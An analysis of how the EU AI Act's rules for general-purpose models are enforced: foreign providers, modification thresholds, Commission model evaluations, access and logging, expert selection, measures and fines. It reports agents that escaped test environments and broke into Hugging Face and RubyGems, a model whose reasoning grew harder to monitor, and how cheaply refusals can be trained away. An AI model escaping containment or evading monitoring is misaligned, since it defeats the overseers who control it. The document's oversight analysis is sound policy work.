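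Developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose best-known models appear to be below the compute threshold, can do without a representative until the Commission designates one of those models and they lose the exemption. Article 54 requires providers to appoint a representative before the model goes on the market, but by the time it is designated, Europeans may have been downloading it for months. The Commission does not say how long a developer then has to find a representative. The Commission would also have to deliver its decision to a company with no legal contact in the EU.

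Even if a developer appoints a representative, the Commission might not be able to control the distribution of its model's weights. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, uses DeepSeek's launch in January 2025 as its main example. The launch led to investigations in 13 jurisdictions, and Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but people could still download the weights. These cases began before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, so they did not test Article 54, but the practical problem would be the same under the Act. CEPS recommends giving legal duties to the sites that distribute models, including Hugging Face and GitHub.

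### European companies that modify a foreign model

A European company can become the provider of a model that somebody else trained if, in the European Commission's view, its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission looks for a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

For GLM-5, the limit is about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that trains the model further on a billion tokens of its own documents uses about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of the limit. To exceed it, the company would have to train on about 9.5 trillion tokens, a third of the size of GLM-5's original dataset. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed the limit for now.

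A European company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, including any new training data. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version has high-impact capabilities too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the duties in Article 55.

Some developers do not publish enough for anyone to estimate the original model's compute. The limit is then a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic-risk status, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. A company that modifies an undocumented model without that status therefore becomes a provider at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about a seventieth of the limit for GLM-5. Z.ai reduces the legal risk for its European users by publishing GLM-5's parameter and token counts.

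For nearly all European users of Chinese open-weight models, the duties for the model remain with the developer in China. This protects small companies from rules meant for the largest ones, but if the developer ignores the Act, there may be nobody the EU can easily hold responsible. The one-third rule of thumb for compute works particularly badly for safeguards, because training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes very little compute. The Commission's broader test, which includes changes in systemic risk, could cover such training, but the Commission tells companies in its FAQ that they become providers only above the one-third limit.

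A Chinese developer could also pass its duties on to another company by barring its model from the EU market. If a company receives the model outside the EU and then sells a product containing it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider, however little it has changed the model. The company would then have to summarise training data that it may never have seen.

### Mythos Preview before general release

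In 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos Preview model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. According to the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, there is little doubt that Mythos would qualify as a model with systemic risk. It is less clear whether the Act applied to it during this period.

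Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CMS thinks that Anthropic could probably have relied on the exemption and that Project Glasswing probably did not count as real-world testing. This is debatable because the participants were looking for flaws in software that people use, so they were testing their own code at least as much as Anthropic's model.

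The exemption also ends when a model is placed on the market, which requires neither a public release nor payment. If Anthropic gave even one participant access in the EU as part of its business, it arguably supplied the model there. According to CEPS, the participants included ENISA, an EU agency, by June 2026. That makes the argument considerably stronger than if only American companies had used Mythos in the United States.

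Part of Article 2 covers AI systems whose output is used in the EU, but CMS finds it unclear whether this would apply if someone used a model blocked in the EU to hack European computers. The provision refers to systems rather than models, so it would be a doubtful basis for imposing the duties on model providers.

Anthropic later released Fable 5, which CEPS describes as a version of Mythos with guardrails. If Fable 5 shared a pre-training run with Mythos Preview and was available in the EU, the Commission would treat Mythos Preview as an early stage of a model that reached the market. The Commission holds that the duty to assess and reduce risk starts with the pre-training run, so the duty would also have covered the months of restricted access. Anthropic could still have invoked the exemption for that period, and the guidelines do not explain how the exemption would affect the duty.

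### The Hugging Face incident and the exemption for testing

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Anthropic and Google have reported similar incidents with their own models. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission applies the rules for general-purpose models to the models that agents run on. The dispute is about whether those rules apply during testing.

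When the Commission sent its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had argued the research exemption puts such tests outside the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, centred on when something enters the market. A model under test may not have entered the market, even if it has already done damage elsewhere.

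A Commission official conceded part of this argument, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which draws on a Euronews report. The official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

The text of the Act gives this position little support. Article 2 makes model providers' duties depend on placing a model on the market, and a company whose agents escape has not offered them to anyone. The incident also does not fit well within the exception for real-world testing, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system, for its intended purpose, to gather data, and nobody planned the incident.

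The Commission's own definition of a model gives it a better argument. It told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If the agents ran on a new version of a model that OpenAI already sold in Europe, and both versions came from the same pre-training run, then legally the model was on the market before the test began. The exemption would therefore not apply, and the Commission would not need a theory about escapes. Article 55 also explicitly covers risks that arise from a model's development. If the agents ran on an entirely new model, OpenAI's defence would be much stronger.

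The same definition could also help OpenAI, because if the pre-training run belonged to a model released before August 2025, that model would still be in its transition period. And the EU's Court of Justice could reject the Commission's broad definition.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required it to, but they warn that future incidents may not be reportable. The Commission seems to think that the reporting duty can cover tests. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about another incident, in May 2026, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

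The Commission could open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

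The timing might give OpenAI another defence. Stan (2026) pointed out in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that news of the break-in came days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. The Commission said in its guidelines that it would enforce the duties against providers that were not fully compliant on that date. A case about weaknesses that OpenAI still had in August would therefore be safer than one about the events of July alone.

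### Which foreign developers signed the Code of Practice

Signing the Code changes how the Commission supervises a company. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, also included Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

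No Chinese developer was on the August 2025 list, and there is no sign that one has joined since. The European Commission suggests that companies that have not signed the Code compare their own measures with the Code's. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because it knows less about what they do. With signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and may take this into account when setting a fine.

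### Collecting a fine from a company without EU assets

The large American developers have subsidiaries, bank accounts and paying customers in the EU, so the Commission could probably collect a fine from them. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, member states enforce the Commission's fines through their ordinary civil procedures, much as they would a court judgment. The treaty has no force in the United States or China. American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other governments' penalties, and a Chinese court seems unlikely to enforce an EU fine against a Chinese AI company.

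A developer without a European office might still have assets in Europe to seize. If European businesses pay to use its API, a national court might order them to pay the Commission the money they owe the developer. Alibaba, which runs cloud data centres in Germany, is more exposed to seizure than a start-up that only posts model weights online and earns nothing in Europe.

European data protection authorities have had trouble collecting fines from Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company. The French, Italian and Greek authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The Dutch authority said it would examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. A Chinese developer that hoped to expand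 in Europe would have more reason to pay than Clearview did, because authorities could seize any assets it later brought into the EU.

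## How the Commission evaluates a model itself

Before the Commission restricts a foreign model or fines its developer, it usually needs to know what the model can do and how the developer manages the risks. It can ask the company for this information under Article 91 of the AI Act, or examine the model itself under Article 92, in which case the company must give it access. By early December 2026 the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 companies, but there was no public sign that it had opened an evaluation of any model.

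### From a request for information to an evaluation

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible for their answers. Before the Commission sends a request, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which may make the request unnecessary.

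Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its provider is meeting its obligations, but only if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It can start this second kind of evaluation without an alert or an earlier request for information. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which has no veto.

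Suppose a small French developer tells the Commission that it trained its model without pirated books, but gives only vague answers about where the data came from. The AI Office could test whether the model can reproduce passages from such books, even though the model poses no systemic risk. If criminals used a leading American model to shut down hospital networks in several countries, the Office could test that model's hacking ability without sending a questionnaire first.

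Neither purpose clearly covers a model whose systemic-risk status is undecided. Before designating GLM-5, which appears to be below the compute threshold, the Commission would want to know whether its capabilities match those of the leading models. But Article 92 allows an investigation of systemic risk only for models that already have systemic-risk status, and a compliance check requires an obligation that Z.ai might be breaching. The Commission could argue that high-impact capabilities trigger the status automatically under Article 51, and that it is checking whether Z.ai is ignoring the resulting duties. This argument is somewhat circular, because the evaluation would have to establish the high-impact capabilities that justify carrying it out.

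Open weights make this less of a problem in practice, because the Commission can download GLM-5 and test it without asking Z.ai. At one byte per parameter, the model's 744 billion parameters take up 744 gigabytes, so the Commission would need at least ten Nvidia H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, to load it. It would still depend on Z.ai for the training data and the company's own test results. With a closed American model, the Commission can do only what any paying customer can do unless the company gives it more access, so the power to demand access matters most for American developers.

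### What an access decision must specify

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces (APIs) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but leaves the details to a separate act, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers took effect.

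A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including a time limit. The Commission may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much work it can do in a given time). Throughput can determine what an evaluation finds. If a model succeeds at a cyberattack once in every 100 attempts, evaluators have about a 10 percent chance of seeing it succeed in ten attempts and about a 63 percent chance in 100. A test with 200 such tasks, 100 attempts at each and an hour per attempt takes 20,000 hours of running time. That is almost three months with ten sessions running at once, or about four days with 200.

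The regulation names six kinds of access that a decision may include. It does not explain what each is for, but evaluators could use them in the following ways:

| Access | Example of what an evaluator could do |
|---|---|
| API | Send the model thousands of test tasks, as a customer would |
| Internal access | Try versions and tools that the company keeps from customers |
| Source code | Read how the company's software filters requests and answers |
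| Model weights | Train the model further to remove its refusals, then test what it can do |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check how well the company protects the model against theft |
| System state during use | Read or change the model's internal activity while it works on a task |

The access the Commission requests has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission would have trouble justifying a demand for a model's weights to find out whether a chatbot recites copyrighted books. It would have a much better case if it wanted to know whether a model could help design a pathogen after someone removed its safeguards.

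Access may also extend to "all levels of access granted to employees", and the regulation does not treat this as an upper limit. This could be very useful for testing dangerous capabilities, because evaluators can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have carried out the request. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra. This avoids underestimating the model's capabilities but may overestimate them. Developers often have internal versions without refusal training, and an evaluator with an employee's access could test one of those instead.

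Providers must make sure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede the evaluation. An ordinary customer's usage limits would probably count if they made the tests too slow, and so would a filter that blocked the evaluators' questions about explosives. The provider must give access without undue delay and within the time limit. It can ask for an extension before the limit expires, but it must give reasons, and the Commission considers whether more time would harm the investigation.

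The Commission decides on the technical means of access to a model's weights, so it could have its evaluators work on the provider's own computers instead of taking a copy. This would reduce the risk of theft, but the evaluators would be using machines that the provider controls.

### Switching off the provider's logs

Companies that run models on their own computers normally record what users ask and what the model answers. The European Commission can require a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access to the model, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

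A company that could read the Commission's test questions might train the next version of its model to do well on them. It could also work out what the Commission suspected. If most of the questions were about the electricity grid, its lawyers could start preparing to defend the model's record on infrastructure attacks before the evaluation was over. The company might also include the questions in later training data by accident, which would make the test useless for future models.

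But companies also need logs for security. Article 55 requires them to protect their models against theft, and someone using an evaluator's stolen password would be harder to detect with the logs switched off. Tests can also go wrong, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. If agents escaped during a Commission evaluation, investigators would want a full record of what they had done.

The words "to the extent necessary" allow a compromise. For example, a company could keep recording who connects and how much data leaves its network, but not the content of the questions and answers. The regulation does not require the Commission to replace the disabled logs with its own records. Keeping such records would be wise, since a provider that disputes a finding will ask exactly what the evaluators did.

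### How the Commission chooses outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through a public call for expressions of interest, and can use such a call to set up a standing list from which it later picks experts without a new procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts under the EU's procurement rules.

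Experts must be independent of all providers, including the one whose model they evaluate. The European Commission must consider whether an expert shares ownership, governance, management, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider any earlier evaluations the expert has done for the Commission, and any contracts the expert has had with any provider over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. Each expert must submit a declaration of interests and stay independent throughout the appointment.

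Under the 12-month check, the Commission has to take a candidate's contracts into account but does not have to reject everyone who has one. Suppose it wants to evaluate an OpenAI model in March 2027, and a candidate finished a project for Google in June 2026. The contract counts because it falls within the 12 months, even though Google is not the company under evaluation. The Commission could still decide that a small project for a competitor does not affect the candidate's judgement. It could also look further back than March 2026, since 12 months is the minimum.

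A strict ban would leave few people to choose from. The organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models usually gained it by working with the developers, because nobody else could give them access. Apollo Research in London, for example, has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. University researchers are more likely to pass the independence check, but fewer of them have tested an unreleased frontier model.

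The criteria cover ties to companies but not to governments. A former employee of the American institute CAISI could therefore help evaluate an American or Chinese model, unless their declaration of interests revealed another problem. The Commission might prefer to avoid using such a person, especially if the institute had already published its view of the model.

Experts must also keep business secrets confidential and follow security protocols, and the Commission has to assess this before it appoints them. A provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission can end an appointment over an objection only if the provider's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. The Commission can also dismiss an expert on its own initiative if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, or if they fail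 to protect confidential information.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. The Asian recipients may well have included Chinese developers, although companies in Japan and South Korea also build general-purpose models.

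Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, had found the AI Office very cooperative before August. He thought the requests showed that it now expected companies to have already worked out whether their models were general-purpose models and whether they posed systemic risk, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. He thought it also expected them to have signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply with its contents. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

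The document was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler did not consider the request simple. Under EU competition law, a company can leave a "simple request" unanswered without risking a fine. The AI Act makes no such distinction, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request under Article 91.

Sending questionnaires to this many companies lets the Commission compare their answers. If ten providers describe how they test for cyberattack capabilities and an eleventh writes only two sentences, the Office knows to ask the eleventh for more detail. The questionnaires can also lead to an evaluation, because an unsatisfactory answer allows the Office to evaluate a model for compliance.

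### Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

EU officials told reporters at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their agents' break-ins before the public knew of them, according to a report on the website of Euronext, the stock exchange operator. The officials expected more information from both companies and left open whether they would follow up formally.

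By 9 October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

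*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson later described the questions in more detail. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

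The question about monitoring concerns a weakness that OpenAI disclosed in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra. According to Martino Lena, the company reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway and relied mainly on its underlying alignment, meaning that the model should not be inclined to do harm. It said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. The Commission can ask OpenAI for the evidence behind its decision to release the model, but it would probably need its own tests to judge whether the model is as well aligned as the company believes.

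Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a model for compliance only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so the Office's dissatisfaction with the voluntary documents was not enough. In early December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' formal replies, though it could have investigated systemic risk without waiting for them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models very probably exceed the compute threshold, although the Commission has not published a list that would confirm their status.

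### Evaluations and findings by December 2026

There is no public evidence that the Commission had opened an Article 92 evaluation of any model by early December 2026. The evidence that it had not is fairly strong for OpenAI and Anthropic, because Stanciuc reported that a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg the Commission had "only sent requests for information". The evidence is weaker for other developers. The Act does not require the Commission to announce an evaluation, so one could be under way without the public knowing, although the Commission would have had to consult the AI Board.

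The investigations that Bloomberg expected for December or January would not necessarily include a model evaluation. They would be proceedings that can end in a fine, and such proceedings are legally separate from evaluations. The European Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings, so it could evaluate a model without accusing anyone of an infringement. It could also open proceedings based on documents alone, without testing the model.

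The Commission does not appear to have published its own finding about the capabilities or risks of any named model. The American institute has published one about a Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Neither Article 92 nor the new regulation requires the Commission to publish its results, and much of what it learned would be confidential. If it found a model dangerous, the public might first hear of it when the Commission ordered changes or restricted the model.

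ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has had access to Anthropic's Mythos, but had to negotiate it with the company. Article 92 gives the Commission, not ENISA, the power to demand access to a model. Any tests ENISA runs on Mythos are not Article 92 evaluations, and their results are not Commission findings.

Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. In the autumn, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to EU leaders, with support from two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, the organisations called on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify the training compute and evaluation results that companies report, since the most demanding duties rely on providers'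 own declarations.

The Commission's questionnaires can reveal that a developer never ran a test, but they are much less useful for finding out whether it ran one badly. A developer that gave its model too little time or the wrong tools could honestly report that the model had failed the test.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The AI Office is also working on a less adversarial approach called embedded evaluation. Outside evaluators are given much the same access as an employee to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invited experts to an online workshop on the subject in January 2027.

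An evaluator who spends six months in a laboratory can learn things they would not learn in a two-week test. For example, they might find out that the safety team had asked for more time before a release, or that a monitoring system had been switched off during a busy month. They may also grow close to the people they are supposed to judge, so the Office wants to discuss rotating evaluators and making them wait before they take certain other jobs.

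Rules on access and publication will probably be harder to settle. The European Commission asks whether evaluators should have access to internal-only models, training data and incident records, and whether they should be told about new training methods in advance. It also asks who should resolve disputes about the scope of the work, on what grounds a company could delay or redact a report, and whether evaluators should state in the report if the missing material affects its conclusions. Without limits on redaction, a company could withhold the most important result and let evaluators publish the rest.

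At an earlier, more general workshop on 15 July, experts from 19 organisations discussed an AI Office proposal to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Providers bring in these evaluators to help meet their own duties under Article 55, whereas the Commission appoints experts under Article 92. The Office wants the evaluators to be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence, which is difficult if the provider pays for the evaluation. Participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence.

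The two kinds of work could also conflict. If an organisation spent 2027 working inside Anthropic under contract, and the Commission wanted to appoint it for an Article 92 evaluation soon afterwards, it would have to disclose that contract, even if the evaluation was of an OpenAI model. Because so few organisations have the relevant experience, a successful embedding programme could leave the Commission with fewer independent experts for its own evaluations.

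Embedding also depends on the companies' cooperation. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, and that a few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. She thinks Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but argues that safety should not depend on a company's discretion. An Article 92 decision would not, at least legally, depend on the company's agreement.

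She argues more broadly that access is not enough, because companies have to decide what counts as "safe", when a test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and better science alone cannot settle these questions. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the stages at which developers make these judgements, so that it can compare their choices without having to set a single standard. But a company could describe its choices clearly and still have a dangerous model, so the Commission would still need to run its own tests.

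Hungary wants to go much further than the AI Office. In October its government proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts in an informal paper (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). The team could take part while companies were developing and testing their models, assess the risks, and slow or stop the development of a model it considered dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, defended the idea on 1 December before a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels, arguing that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

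The assessments Hungary proposes resemble what the Commission can already demand under Article 92. The Act also lets the Commission restrict a model on the EU market, but it does not expressly let it stop development by halting a training run in California or Hangzhou, so Hungary's proposal would probably require a change in the law. European officials inside an American laboratory would also need at least the company's practical cooperation.

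### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

The unit responsible for this work has about 40 people. Virkkunen put the number at over 40 in June 2026, Stan counted 36 in July, and the New York Times reported about 40 in September (as cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Even the highest figure is little more than one person for each company that received a request in August.

The Office can also call on outside help. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, and can draw on the 60 members of the scientific panel. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety, covering risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Contractors can build and run tests, but the Office's staff must still decide what to test and whether the results justify action against a company.

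Critics doubt that this is enough. Uuk cites a New York Times finding that limited staff and budget had hampered enforcement of the Act and that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He also thought the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such a fast-changing field.

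The Commission answered the question about its capacity before most of this criticism appeared. In her June reply to Piotr Müller, Virkkunen pointed to the number of staff and the safety unit's technical expertise, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe. In October she said the Office had started enforcing the rules and that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps", Bot Mutiny reported. She did not say in either statement how many models the Office could evaluate at once.

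A rough calculation suggests that the Office could manage a few evaluations but not routine testing of every leading model. If two people spent two weeks on each of 30 replies, the work would take 120 person-weeks, or a manageable three weeks for a unit of 40. But if an evaluation took six people three months, four at once would occupy 24 people, more than half of the unit, leaving the rest to handle notifications, incident reports and every other provider.

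Cybersecurity expertise suits the incidents of 2026, but the Act also covers risks such as biological weapons, for which the Office would need other specialists. An evaluation that took three months could also describe a version that customers no longer used, since Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 within a year. The Commission treats versions from the same pre-training run as one model, so the finding would remain legally relevant in some cases, but evaluators would have to check whether the newer version behaved the same way.

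## Measures, fines and review by the EU courts

If the Commission finds a problem with a model, it can tell the provider to fix it, restrict the model in the EU, or fine the provider. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had done any of these under the rules for general-purpose models, so the EU courts had no such decision to review. But the courts have ruled on challenges to similar decisions under the EU's laws on online platforms, and those judgments are the best available guide to how they might handle a dispute about a model.

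### What the Commission can request

Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request measures from providers where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and authorised representatives. For example, if a provider has not published a summary of its training data, the Commission can demand one. It can also request measures to reduce risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

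This list omits Article 55, which contains the safety and security duties. If the Commission learned from a company's documents that its protection against theft was poor, it could fine the company for breaching Article 55. But it can request compliance only with Articles 53 and 54, and it can request risk reduction only after an evaluation. The Act's preamble, which Springlex reproduces, refers more generally to enforcing "the obligations" through requests. A preamble can only help to interpret an article, though, so it would be legally safer for the Commission to evaluate the model first.

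Read literally, Article 93 requires the Commission to evaluate a model before asking for better safeguards, but not before asking a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. But EU law also requires authorities to choose the mildest measure that works, so a company could easily challenge a withdrawal if the Commission had neither tested the model nor explained why a milder measure would fail.

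The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means stopping further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it. For a closed American model, the two have much the same effect, because the company can switch off access for its EU customers. Z.ai could delete GLM-5's files from its own pages, but not the copies on other people's servers. The Commission could not use Article 93 to make Hugging Face remove a copy someone else had uploaded, because the article covers only requests to providers.

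### Why a request is binding in practice

Although the European Commission "requests" these measures under Article 93, *Article 101* lets it fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry them out. The maximum fine is the same as for breaching the Act itself. A company that considers a request unlawful can challenge it in court, but it risks a fine if it ignores the request.

The Commission may lack the power to penalise a company for each day it fails to comply. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which normally grow with each day of non-compliance, when it explains how to set the amount, but the sentence that creates the power to punish mentions only fines. Under the EU's two main platform laws, the Commission can charge a company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it disobeys. Without a similar power here, a rich company might treat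 a fine as the price of keeping its model on sale, although the Commission could try to fine it again if it carried on.

### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

Before the Commission requests measures, the AI Office can start a structured dialogue with the provider, as it can before requesting information. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a model's systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. For example, an American developer whose agents had escaped from a test might promise to run future tests without an internet connection and let outsiders check that it does. The company would avoid a finding that it had broken the law, and the Commission would get an enforceable promise without a long argument over what the model could do.

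Only providers of models with systemic risk can use this option. A developer that disputes its model's classification would therefore have to accept it, at least temporarily, before settling a case this way.

Breaking a binding commitment is not a separate ground for a fine under Article 101. But under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which also governs access to models, the European Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the Commission closed the case on the basis of misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. For example, a company that settled a case about cyberattacks could face proceedings again a year later if an update made the model much better at biology.

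### Interim measures

The same regulation lets the Commission act much faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission also needs a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence available before a full investigation points to a breach.

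Suppose a developer releases a model in Europe, and a week later leaked documents indicate that it skipped its planned tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons. The Commission could, within days, order the company to stop offering the model and investigate afterwards. If the company had tested properly and met all its other duties, but users then discovered a dangerous ability that everyone had missed, the Commission could not use this power and would have to rely on Article 93.

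The regulation does not limit how long an interim measure can last, nor does it require the Commission to hear the company first. Article 94 of the Act offers some protection by giving providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. Article 18 requires authorities to give reasons and normally to allow a company at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases, they can act first and hear the company afterwards. The conditions for interim measures closely follow the wording of this exception, so the Commission probably intends to use it.

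The legal basis for these interim measures is open to challenge. The EU's platform laws give the Commission power to order interim measures, but Articles 93 and 101 of the AI Act do not mention them. The Commission created the power in an implementing regulation, based on provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. A provider could argue that stopping the sale of a product is much more than a procedural detail, and that only the European Parliament and the member states could authorise it. The Commission could reasonably answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only sets out how to do so quickly. However, Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine, which suggests that the legislators had not planned for such measures.

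### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If T is the turnover, then

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million

For a company with a turnover of €300 million, 3 percent is €9 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million, or 5 percent of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the smaller the company, the larger the maximum fine is as a share of its turnover. The 3 percent limit is low for an EU digital law, compared with 6 percent under the Digital Services Act and 10 percent under the Digital Markets Act.

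The date of the decision can greatly affect the maximum fine for companies that grow as fast as the leading AI developers. If the preceding year means the year before the fine, as it does in EU competition law, a company whose turnover rises from €5 billion to €20 billion faces a maximum of €150 million one year and €600 million the next. Article 101 also refers to the turnover of providers but does not specify whether that includes their parent companies. If a laboratory with a turnover of €300 million belonged to a group with €20 billion, the ceiling would be €15 million based on the laboratory's turnover or €600 million based on the group's.

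The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, giving wrong or incomplete information, ignoring a requested measure, or refusing access for an evaluation. It must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The fine must be proportionate and reflect how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made in a dialogue or under the Code of Practice. The maximum fine is the same for refusing access to a model as for failing to make it safe, so a company cannot count on a smaller fine by keeping evaluators out.

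The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day the conduct ended. Requests for information or access, invitations to a structured dialogue, and the opening of proceedings restart the five-year period. If a company gave a misleading answer on 1 October 2026 and the Commission requested information about it two years later, the new deadline would be October 2033. Further restarts could extend the deadline to October 2036 at the latest, not counting time when the case was before the EU courts.

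### The provider's defence

Before it imposes a fine, the European Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Commission does not have to consider anything that arrives late. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, with at most 4,700 characters per page. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are of a reasonable length.

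Three weeks is a short time to answer a technical finding. A developer would want to repeat the Commission's tests, check whether the evaluators used the right settings, and perhaps run different tests of its own. With enough computing power, it could repeat many of the Commission's tests in time, but a study of how people use the model for biology might take months. The developer can ask for an extension, as it can when the Commission demands access to a model.

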